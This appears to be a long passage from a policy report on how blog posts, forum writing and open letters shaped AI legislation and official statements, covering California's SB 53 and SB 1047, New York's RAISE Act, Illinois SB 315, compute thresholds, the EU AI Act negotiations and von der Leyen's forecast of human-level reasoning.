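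The legislature added duties that ARC Evals had not worked out. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

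The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe 300 times as much under the EU's rules.

SB 53 contains better evidence of its origins than most statutes do. One of its findings is that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them report enough. This makes the company policies a documented source of the law. ARC Evals had predicted this sequence in 2023, when it said that company policies would be a testbed for regulation. Its post influenced the law indirectly, through Anthropic and the companies that followed Anthropic.

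Others also pushed for the bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener amended the bill after an expert report commissioned by the governor recommended transparency. Anthropic endorsed the bill. It already had a safety framework, so a duty to publish one added little burden.

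The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and they replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The rewrite removed the prohibition. The stated aim in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is "to create more transparency", a phrase that SB 53 also uses.

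Lobbying explains the changes to New York's bill better than forum posts do. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry. New York still went further than California on enforcement. A new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million, according to BillTrack50. Hochul signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

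Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as modelled largely on the other two. It is the first of the three to require an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a compliance audit, so the auditor checks whether a company follows the rules, the most important of which the company wrote itself. Parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm also thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since frontier developers operate in all of them.

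| Text | Trigger | Response | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR post, September 2023 | Capabilities that current protections can't handle | Pause development, deployment or both | Outsiders can verify and criticise | None |
| Anthropic policy, September 2023 | Results of tests for the next safety level | "Pause the scaling" until safeguards are ready | Advice from ARC Evals, but no outside auditor | None |
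| UK paper, October 2023 | Risk thresholds set by each company | "Preparations to pause" | "External verification" and reports to governments | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Risks the company has defined as "intolerable" | "Not to develop or deploy" if safeguards fall short | Explain the role of outsiders, "if at all" | None |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Measurable risk tiers that the company must justify | "Only proceed" if the risks are acceptable | Independent evaluators and the AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
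| SB 53, September 2025 | The company's own thresholds for catastrophic risk | Follow its own framework | Disclose any use of outside assessors; report incidents to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, July 2026 | Much as in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

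Outside the EU, the penalties grew as the promise to stop got weaker. The EU's Code fits Hubinger's reading in the 2023 debate better than the other one, since a company must stop if it can't show that the risks are acceptable. The three states' laws fit neither reading. They require companies to disclose their plans and follow them, which regulates company frameworks instead of treating them as a substitute for regulation, but doesn't make them a route to a pause. Christiano and Karnofsky were right that voluntary policies would make regulation easier to pass, though their critics can fairly reply that the rules that passed were mostly the easy ones.

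### Companies that changed their promises

A law that enforces a company's own framework is only as strong as the framework, and companies have been rewriting theirs.

ARC Evals had anticipated the main reason, which was that the policies might make things worse if careful companies paused and careless ones didn't. It suggested a clause that would let a company continue if its rivals' work was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, including pushing hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

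OpenAI adopted a milder clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk.

Anthropic kept its original promise for longer. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while others carried on would not make anyone safer. It now plans to delay development if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It has also promised to publish more about the risks of its models.

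That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made its promise anyway and people cited it as proof that such promises were possible. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the promise, but the law lets companies revise their frameworks as long as they explain why. Anthropic had also written a separate document to comply with the law, so California could probably never have enforced the promise.

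### Where the compute thresholds came from

Most of these laws define which developers they cover with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the American compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers training a model with more than that had to tell the government about their plans, their security and their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more poses systemic risk.

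A standard rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and training tokens are the text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

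Take Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training compute is therefore nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the American one. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens. The rule underestimates compute for newer models, because companies now also train them extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. SB 53 counts that computation too.

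The rule itself comes from a 2020 academic preprint on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. Regulating by compute also had academic backing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 preprint by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed using training compute to decide which models to regulate. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code.

The evidence for informal influence is much weaker for the compute thresholds than for safety frameworks. Officials put the two thresholds into the order and the Act without explaining in either text why they chose those figures. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold is just below that and the American one is above every model then on the market, which suggests that officials looked at existing models and picked a round number above or below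 the leading one. Forum writers also discussed compute limits, but no document links a particular post to either figure.

The American compute threshold remained in use after the order that introduced it was revoked. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is the order's exact wording and unusual enough to be strong evidence that California's legislators copied it. They took the law's main duty from the companies. They also limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York had planned to cover only models that also cost over $100 million to train, but adopted California's definition in the final version of its law.

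A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, then within two years a developer can match a 10^26 model with 10^25 operations and fall outside the American laws. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer at the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with it, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or take capabilities into account.

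California has planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

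## Posts and open letters used as evidence in official statements

In speeches, politicians often make factual claims about AI without giving a source, as officials did with the compute thresholds. A speechwriter usually begins with the policy. If a president wants a more flexible budget, the speechwriter looks for evidence that planning ahead is hard, and a famous executive's forecast about AI is enough. An early draft may credit the executive, but then advisers shorten the speech, somebody decides that "some people expect" sounds weak, and the president presents the forecast as her own. Listeners can't tell whether it came from a survey, an interview or a blog post, because speeches have no footnotes.

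Officials are more likely to name the post or open letter they drew on when naming it helps them. A politician who warns that AI could kill everyone sounds less eccentric if she can say that hundreds of experts agree.

### The one-sentence statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

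The organisers wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. This is close to what Farrell and Drezner meant by a focal point. The sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction and what governments should do, so people who disagreed about both could sign it, including executives who would not have signed the March letter calling for a pause.

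Within days Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that such reports would worry people and that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 26 October, the week before his summit on AI safety, he quoted the whole sentence in a speech, credited it to hundreds of AI experts, and then told the public not to lose sleep over it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had already quoted it on 13 September in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament and credited it similarly. In the same speech she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as VOV World's *EU chief wants global expert panel on AI* reports.

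These quotations show that the statement reached both leaders' offices, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed a decision. The Commission had proposed the AI Act more than two years before the statement. France and Canada had announced plans in 2018 for an international panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel. Sunak announced his summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out, but he had already met the three company heads who signed it on 24 May, and they could have made the same points to him in person.

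The statement probably did more to change what leaders were willing to say in public. A head of government who brought up human extinction in a speech about technology had previously risked ridicule, but could now quote the people who built the technology. Such an effect on agenda-setting is plausible, though nobody can check what Sunak and von der Leyen would have said without the statement.

Officials also had a choice of open letters. In July 2023 more than 1,370 people, including company founders, chief executives and academics, signed a letter rejecting the idea of "evil robot overlords" destroying humanity, according to Taylor (2023) in Fortune. That was about four times as many as had signed the extinction statement at its release. In a speech eight weeks after the July letter, von der Leyen quoted only the extinction statement. That statement had better-known signatories and was more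 surprising, since people seldom warn that their own product might cause human extinction.

Neither letter is good evidence of what AI researchers as a whole believe, because the signatories chose themselves. A survey is better evidence, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites one that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, covering 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The concern was therefore common but far from unanimous, and listeners would not have learned that from a speech that quoted only signatories.

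### "Already next year"

Von der Leyen made her later claim about human reasoning in two speeches. On 11 February 2025 she told an AI summit in Paris, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On 20 May she told a conference on the EU budget that officials negotiating the current budget had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

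The change from "some expect" to "we expect" turned a forecast by unnamed outsiders into the Commission's own. The Commission's president used it to argue that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, so the budget had to be able to respond fast. *President of European Commission expects human-level AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the speech as a sign that the range of acceptable opinion on AI had shifted. People in AI had made the forecast, the president had repeated it without naming them, and readers interested in AI then took her words as evidence that governments were beginning to accept it.

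The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. EU law entitles the public to such documents, normally within 15 working days, but the Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It said it had relied on professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named Bengio, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission also supplied quotations.

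Press accounts of the reply identify the speakers but not the texts, so it is unclear how much of this was informal writing, though some of it may well have been. In October 2024 Amodei had published a long essay on his website, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which gave 2026 as the earliest date for what he called powerful AI. Altman also makes predictions on his personal blog, while Huang mostly makes his on stage and in interviews. The reply documents the use of statements by people in AI, three of whom ran companies that stood to gain if people believed them. Whether any of the influence came through a blog post is a guess.

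The reply also may not list what the speechwriter had read, because at least one of its links carried a tag from ChatGPT. ChatGPT adds these tags to the web addresses it gives so that website owners can see where their visitors came from, and the tag stays on if somebody copies the address. The tag therefore shows that a person got the link from ChatGPT, but not when they asked or whether ChatGPT wrote the reply.

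If an official asked ChatGPT in May, while drafting the speech, the chatbot helped choose the evidence for a claim by the president of the Commission. If the official asked in the summer, after ICCL's request arrived, someone may have found the link to support a claim the president had already made, and the claim could have come from another source, such as a conversation at the Paris summit. A dated briefing note from May would settle the question.

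### The scientists' letter and the complaint

On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, and a week later there were more than 200. A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), reproduces the letter's main passage. The signatories called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and its sources "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They said that repeating such statements without independent checks damaged Europe's credibility and fed a speculative bubble.

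That passage names Amodei, Huang and Altman but leaves out Bengio, the hardest of the four to dismiss. He is a university professor and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He may have strong opinions about where AI is heading, but he had no product to sell, and he has spent years warning about AI rather than promoting it. The letter also attacks the executives' claims about "superintelligence" and "AGI", although von der Leyen had used neither word in the disputed passage.

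According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson answered that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, but saying that progress had outpaced older forecasts and that plans should not be tied to predictions made five or ten years ago. This fairly explains why the claim was in the speech. The denial is also literally true, since AI can approach human reasoning without reaching it. But most listeners would have heard "we expect this to happen already next year" as a prediction, and the spokesperson didn't defend the sources.

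ICCL then complained about the ChatGPT link to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that public bodies should disclose any use of generative AI in a public document, even if staff have checked the output. The Commission's own guidelines tell staff not to put AI-generated text in public documents. A spokesperson says in RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* that staff use AI every day with human oversight and that the Commission has "our own GPT tool", but that tool would not explain a link tagged by OpenAI's public chatbot.

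Copying a link from a chatbot is much less serious than having it write a document, and ICCL's complaint is stronger as a criticism of sourcing. A chatbot asked for experts who expect human-level AI soon will find some, and an official looking for support for a claim may not ask who disagrees. The European Ombudsman has since looked at AI and record-keeping in a separate case, and *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) calls for more transparency about how outside experts use AI when evaluating projects for EU funds.

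### Whether the source was good enough

The four people were an adequate source for "some expect" and a poor one for "we expect". Company heads see unreleased models and have a better view of the next few months than most professors do. They also raise money on their forecasts. Even if all four had been disinterested, they would have been a small sample from a field that disagreed widely, and the speech used a date from its early end. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* collects the dates at which prominent figures expected AGI, as of 2025:

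| Forecaster | Expected date | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 to 2027 | Interviews |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2027 to 2029 | Blog post |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2028 to 2030 | Various statements |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2030 to 2035 | Public statements |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | 2040 to 2050 or later | Interviews |

The older date in the speech, the Commission's "around 2050", also has problems. It may come from a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom began in 2012, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Anyone who remembered only 2050 would have thought that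 experts expected no such machines before mid-century, although their median answer gave a 10 percent chance by 2024.

Doing most human jobs is also much harder than approaching human reasoning. If this survey was the source, the speech compared forecasts of two different things, which made the drop from 2050 to 2026 look larger than it was.

Von der Leyen could have made her point more convincingly by citing the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and to which the EU had named an adviser. The report, published in January 2025, said that experts disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even over the coming months. Such disagreement is itself a reason to keep a budget flexible. The next EU budget runs from 2028 to 2034, so most of the dates in the table fall within it or before it.

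The forecast probably had little effect on the budget. The Commission had already called for a more flexible budget in February 2025, partly because the war in Ukraine and the pandemic had upset the existing one. The signatories of the letter were more worried about AI policy. One of them, Kris Shrishak of ICCL, wrote *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) with Birhane. They point out that the Commission's AI Continent plan also expects the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They connect such language to the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, and to the electricity and water this would take.

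The shared language shows that the speech was not a slip by one speechwriter. It is weaker evidence that forecasts of AGI caused the spending. European officials had wanted for years to depend less on American cloud companies, and ordinary demand for AI services is enough to justify more data centres. The speech did not cause the plan either, since the plan came out a month earlier.

### Whether the forecast held

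Von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 has held up well. In mathematics and programming, AI has done so and in some respects gone further.

*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a physicist's survey of a field on the border of geometry and string theory, describes how fast AI improved at mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for a silver medal, and 35 in 2025, enough for gold. In July 2025 the physicist was still joking to audiences that AI was about as good as the mathematician Terence Tao had been at twelve. By November 2026 he considered the joke out of date and described a "phase transition" in AI's reasoning over the previous eight or nine months. That puts the change in early 2026, within von der Leyen's "next year". He also recalls the computer scientist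 Christian Szegedy's 2020 prediction that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, which people took as a joke at the time but which now looks conservative.

AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. In programming, as the comparison with *AI 2027* showed, it is strong on tasks that take about a day and weaker on projects that last for weeks. Bengio had pointed to this kind of weakness in a talk to the EU's financial risk board in September 2025. His slides, *The future of AI* (2025), define AGI as AI that is at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks, and list planning and acting independently among the main gaps. They note "some incoherences" in reasoning but also "outstanding progress". AGI had not arrived by his definition, but von der Leyen had not predicted that it would.

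The scientists were therefore wrong to call her claim inaccurate, though their complaint about its sources was valid. One correct forecast doesn't make executives reliable forecasters. From the mid-2010s, Elon Musk repeatedly said that fully self-driving cars were a year or two away, and a government that had planned its roads around his forecasts would have been wrong for most of a decade. Someone who always repeats the earliest prediction will eventually be right about something, so the Commission needed a reason to think this forecast was more reliable. By May 2025 there were some, such as the rapid improvement of models trained to reason step by step, but neither the speech nor the spokesperson's reply mentioned them.

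### Blogs in the International AI Safety Report

Written reports generally do better than speeches because readers can look up their references. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second full edition of a review that governments commissioned at the British summit in 2023. Bengio chairs the review, which summarises research for policymakers without recommending policies.

Official statements cite blogs openly. In one report, at least five of the 24 references numbered 258 to 281 are informal, meaning that an organisation published them on its own blog, newsletter or news page. The count excludes journal articles, preprints, government guidance and web pages that only present a benchmark. Four of the five come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and the fifth is xAI's announcement of its Grok 3 model. None is a forum post. The share in the whole report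 could be quite different, because these references concern the pace of AI progress and what might limit it, and Epoch publishes a great deal on those subjects.

Two of the Epoch posts deal with electricity. One estimates how much power training frontier models will need in 2030, and the other discusses whether developers could get around a shortage by spreading the training across several sites. Figures like these change every few months, so a journal article would often be out of date by the time it appeared. The other two posts are about how fast AI will improve. One argues that experiments are needed to settle the debate over whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development. The other, *The Case for Multi-Decade AI Timelines*, argues that the largest changes are decades away. Readers who follow up the report's informal sources will therefore also find the sceptical case, which von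 der Leyen did not give her audience.

The report also puts an asterisk next to any reference that an AI company published, and next to preprints if at least half the authors work for one. The Grok 3 announcement has an asterisk and the Epoch posts do not. The asterisks address much of what the scientists objected to in the Commission's sourcing, because officials can still use what a company has published while knowing who published it.

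A reference list shows only what the authors chose to cite. A reviewer such as Christiano, who was on the panel for the British paper on frontier risks, can change a paragraph with a comment that never appears in the references.

Bengio's overlapping roles also make it harder to count independent sources. He signed the extinction statement that von der Leyen quoted in 2023, and the Commission named him as a source for her claim in 2025. He chairs the international report and sits on the scientific panel that now advises on the AI Act, according to the European Commission. Each of these roles is legitimate, and he works with dozens of other experts on the report and the panel. But an official who cites the statement, the report and the panel's advice may think they are three independent sources, even though Bengio was involved in all three.

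## Posts and threads in fights over bills

Once legislators publish a bill, people argue about particular clauses rather than AI in general, but few of them read the clauses. A founder who hears that a bill could send her to jail will probably check by reading another post. Many of the legislators who vote on the bill also rely on someone else's summary. A post can therefore determine how most people in the argument understand a clause, even if its author misread it.

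Posts also give lobbyists sentences to repeat in meetings, and campaigns can use them to recruit people to sign letters to show to a committee. Posts can make it harder for politicians to change their minds, because a politician who has told his followers that a proposal is unacceptable will look weak if he accepts it a month later.

### The pause letter and the reply from Brussels

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped, but twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied in April. They included Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache.

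*A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023) disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements" in the Future of Life Institute's open letter and did not take up its request for a pause. It agreed that AI needed significant political attention, promised to put rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" (which the final Act calls general-purpose models) into the AI Act, and asked Presidents von der Leyen and Biden to convene a summit. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was delighted with the reply. "They can think whatever they want as long as they do the right thing," he said in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post.

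The MEPs' reply is stated influence from people who could change the law. But they didn't get the idea of regulating foundation models from the pause letter. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes debates in Parliament on general-purpose AI from the summer of 2022. By March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache had proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. The MEPs wrote that the arrival of powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, so ChatGPT would probably have led to some rules of this kind without the letter.

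The letter did give the twelve a well-publicised chance to commit themselves. They came from five political groups and included Axel Voss, a German conservative who had objected to the high-risk proposal. In November, when three governments tried to remove the rules for foundation models, Voss posted that Parliament could not accept this.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks instead that executives who signed the letter wanted to draw politicians away from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and points out that none of them paused. His explanation fits their later conduct but not what Parliament did next. In June it adopted an Article 28b that would have required every provider of a foundation model to show how it dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and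 democracy. These risks included the harms he says the letter pushed aside, and the largest companies lobbied against the article.

### The autumn dispute over general-purpose models

In 2022, while he was France's digital minister, Cédric O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation". After leaving office and becoming an adviser to the start-up Mistral, he helped organise an open letter against Parliament's text, signed by about 150 European companies. He also wrote that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

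In a public statement on 16 November 2023, reproduced by Willison (2023), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared foundation models to the programming language C. He argued that people can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. He concluded that the law should regulate uses of AI, and that nothing about the models themselves justified a change.

The comparison leaves out how much control a developer has over a model's behaviour. The designers of C cannot make it refuse to compile malware, but a model's developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse some requests and can test it before release. Bengio, Hinton and other experts made a similar point in a letter to the German government, which Marcus quotes at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. Only the developer has access to the training data and the design of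 the safeguards, so a company that builds a product on the model can't fix its underlying flaws. Mensch's argument is stronger for small models, since checking each one for every conceivable use would cost a start-up a lot and prevent little harm.

His statement came too late to explain the French and German position. Both governments had already demanded that the rules be removed, and Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over that demand on 10 November. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he left the meeting thinking the Act had at most a 10 percent chance of passing. Mensch had used the programming-language comparison at a conference on 4 October, as Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported, but the two companies had also been lobbying ministers in private for months.

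Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, and ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, and this became the German position. In France, President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote on Twitter that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. His post is evidence of influence he had through the dinner, not through Twitter.

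The large American companies also had advantages that no blogger has. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. In October the Spanish government, then chairing the Council, began promoting a compromise with heavier duties for the most capable models. Microsoft adjusted its position to this plan on 13 October, four days before the press reported the plan. Google (2023) opposed it in a private paper, arguing that thresholds based on size or computation would fail to identify risk.

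Opponents of self-regulation responded in public. In *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, Meyer (2023) reports that Tegmark argued with Cédric O on X in late November and objected to former ministers lobbying on issues they had handled in office. Experts signed an open letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy (Euronews, 2023), and Marcus urged his readers to support the Spanish compromise. Supporters of the compromise expected its heaviest duties to apply to fewer than 20 companies worldwide, which countered the complaint that the rules would crush start-ups.

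Negotiators reached a deal in December after about 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which developers have duties | All providers of foundation models | Providers regulate themselves through codes of conduct | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk" |
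| Who must deal with wider risks | All providers | No general legal duty | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Compute threshold | None | None | 10^25 operations |

Parliament did not get the general duty to deal with risks that it had proposed, and Mistral gained further because the Act exempts most open models from some of the paperwork. But the three governments did not get self-regulation. The outcome resembles the Spanish plan of October, which predates most of these posts. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, traces the outcome to elements of Parliament's text, the Council's approach and the Spanish proposals.

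Private access therefore explains the changes to the text better than the posts do. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, also attributes the weakening to European start-ups, which governments found more credible than large American companies. The experts' letters may have encouraged Parliament to hold out for binding rules, but the only evidence for this is their timing. The autumn posts most clearly affected the public argument.

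That argument continued after the deal. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that negotiators had added the rules for foundation models late in the process. Marcus pointed out in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act* that the French government itself had raised the subject in May 2022. LeCun's claim was false, but a reader who had followed only the last month of the dispute could easily have believed it.

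### SB 1047 and the posts that changed its definitions

Posts had more effect on the text of California's SB 1047, although they had little to do with its origin. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, traces it partly to a conversation in which a friend of the blog's writer explained AI risk to Senator Scott Wiener, and partly to discussion evenings Wiener attended in San Francisco. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill and supplied many of its details.

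Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would require developers of the largest models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophes, take reasonable precautions and be able to shut down any model in their possession. Dean Ball, who had not yet worked in government, attacked it in his newsletter within days. He argued that, among other problems, it would make it too risky to release powerful open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a long guide that May, Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill and rejected the more alarming claims about it. But he thought the definition of a derivative model, one made by modifying another developer's model, needed fixing because a company could remain responsible for a model that somebody else had largely retrained.

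On 20 May Wiener answered the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024). He wrote that "a flurry of posts on social media", some thoughtful and some inaccurate, had led to a lot of discussion. He had since met many people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community, and was considering changes to the definitions of a covered model and a derivative model. Both definitions were amended in June.

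This is some of the best evidence that informal writing affected a bill on frontier AI. The bill's author mentioned the online attention, the meetings and the definitions he might change, and then changed those definitions. He did not name a particular post, and the people he met may have persuaded him with unpublished arguments, but the posts seem to have led many of them to meet with him.

### Jail for developers

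The claim that SB 1047 would send developers to jail was false. It was circulating by 20 May, when Wiener called it baseless in his letter. In June, Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, and dozens of founders wrote to two committee chairs that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) traces the dispute over criminal liability to a requirement that developers certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the safety rules. Perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that neither a wrong prediction about a model nor harm the model later caused was perjury. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had made a more careful claim, that the bill would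 create criminal liability "in some cases". This was literally true but misleading, because the only case was lying to the government.

The bill required "reasonable" precautions without specifying them, so founders had a fair reason to be nervous. An engineer might not want to swear that she had met a standard she couldn't define, but a sincere mistake about it would not have been a crime.

In August Wiener removed the perjury clause anyway and replaced it with a civil penalty. He mentioned in his announcement that opponents had misrepresented the clause. The false reading had helped to change the text, because defending the clause was more trouble for Wiener than it was worth. The same package replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several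 of these changes in a letter to legislators in July, so its request explains most of the package better than the posts do.

### A ban on open models

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most visible campaign against the bill, with social media posts, podcasts, a website and an open letter. The firm argued that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", according to Fortune (2024). Y Combinator went further in its letter, warning that a "kill switch" could amount to a ban on open models. A developer can't switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so requiring developers to do this would make it impossible to release an open model lawfully.

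Wiener said he had never intended such a duty. The first version of the clause was unclear enough that critics could reasonably worry about it, and in June he amended the bill so that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. From then on the claim was false, but it spread further. Fei-Fei Li, a well-known Stanford AI researcher, repeated it in an opinion essay for Fortune in early August. The same week Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener that developers would have to "add kill switches to their AI systems", and the committee's Democrats published her letter. Wiener replied on 11 August that some of her claims were inaccurate and that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

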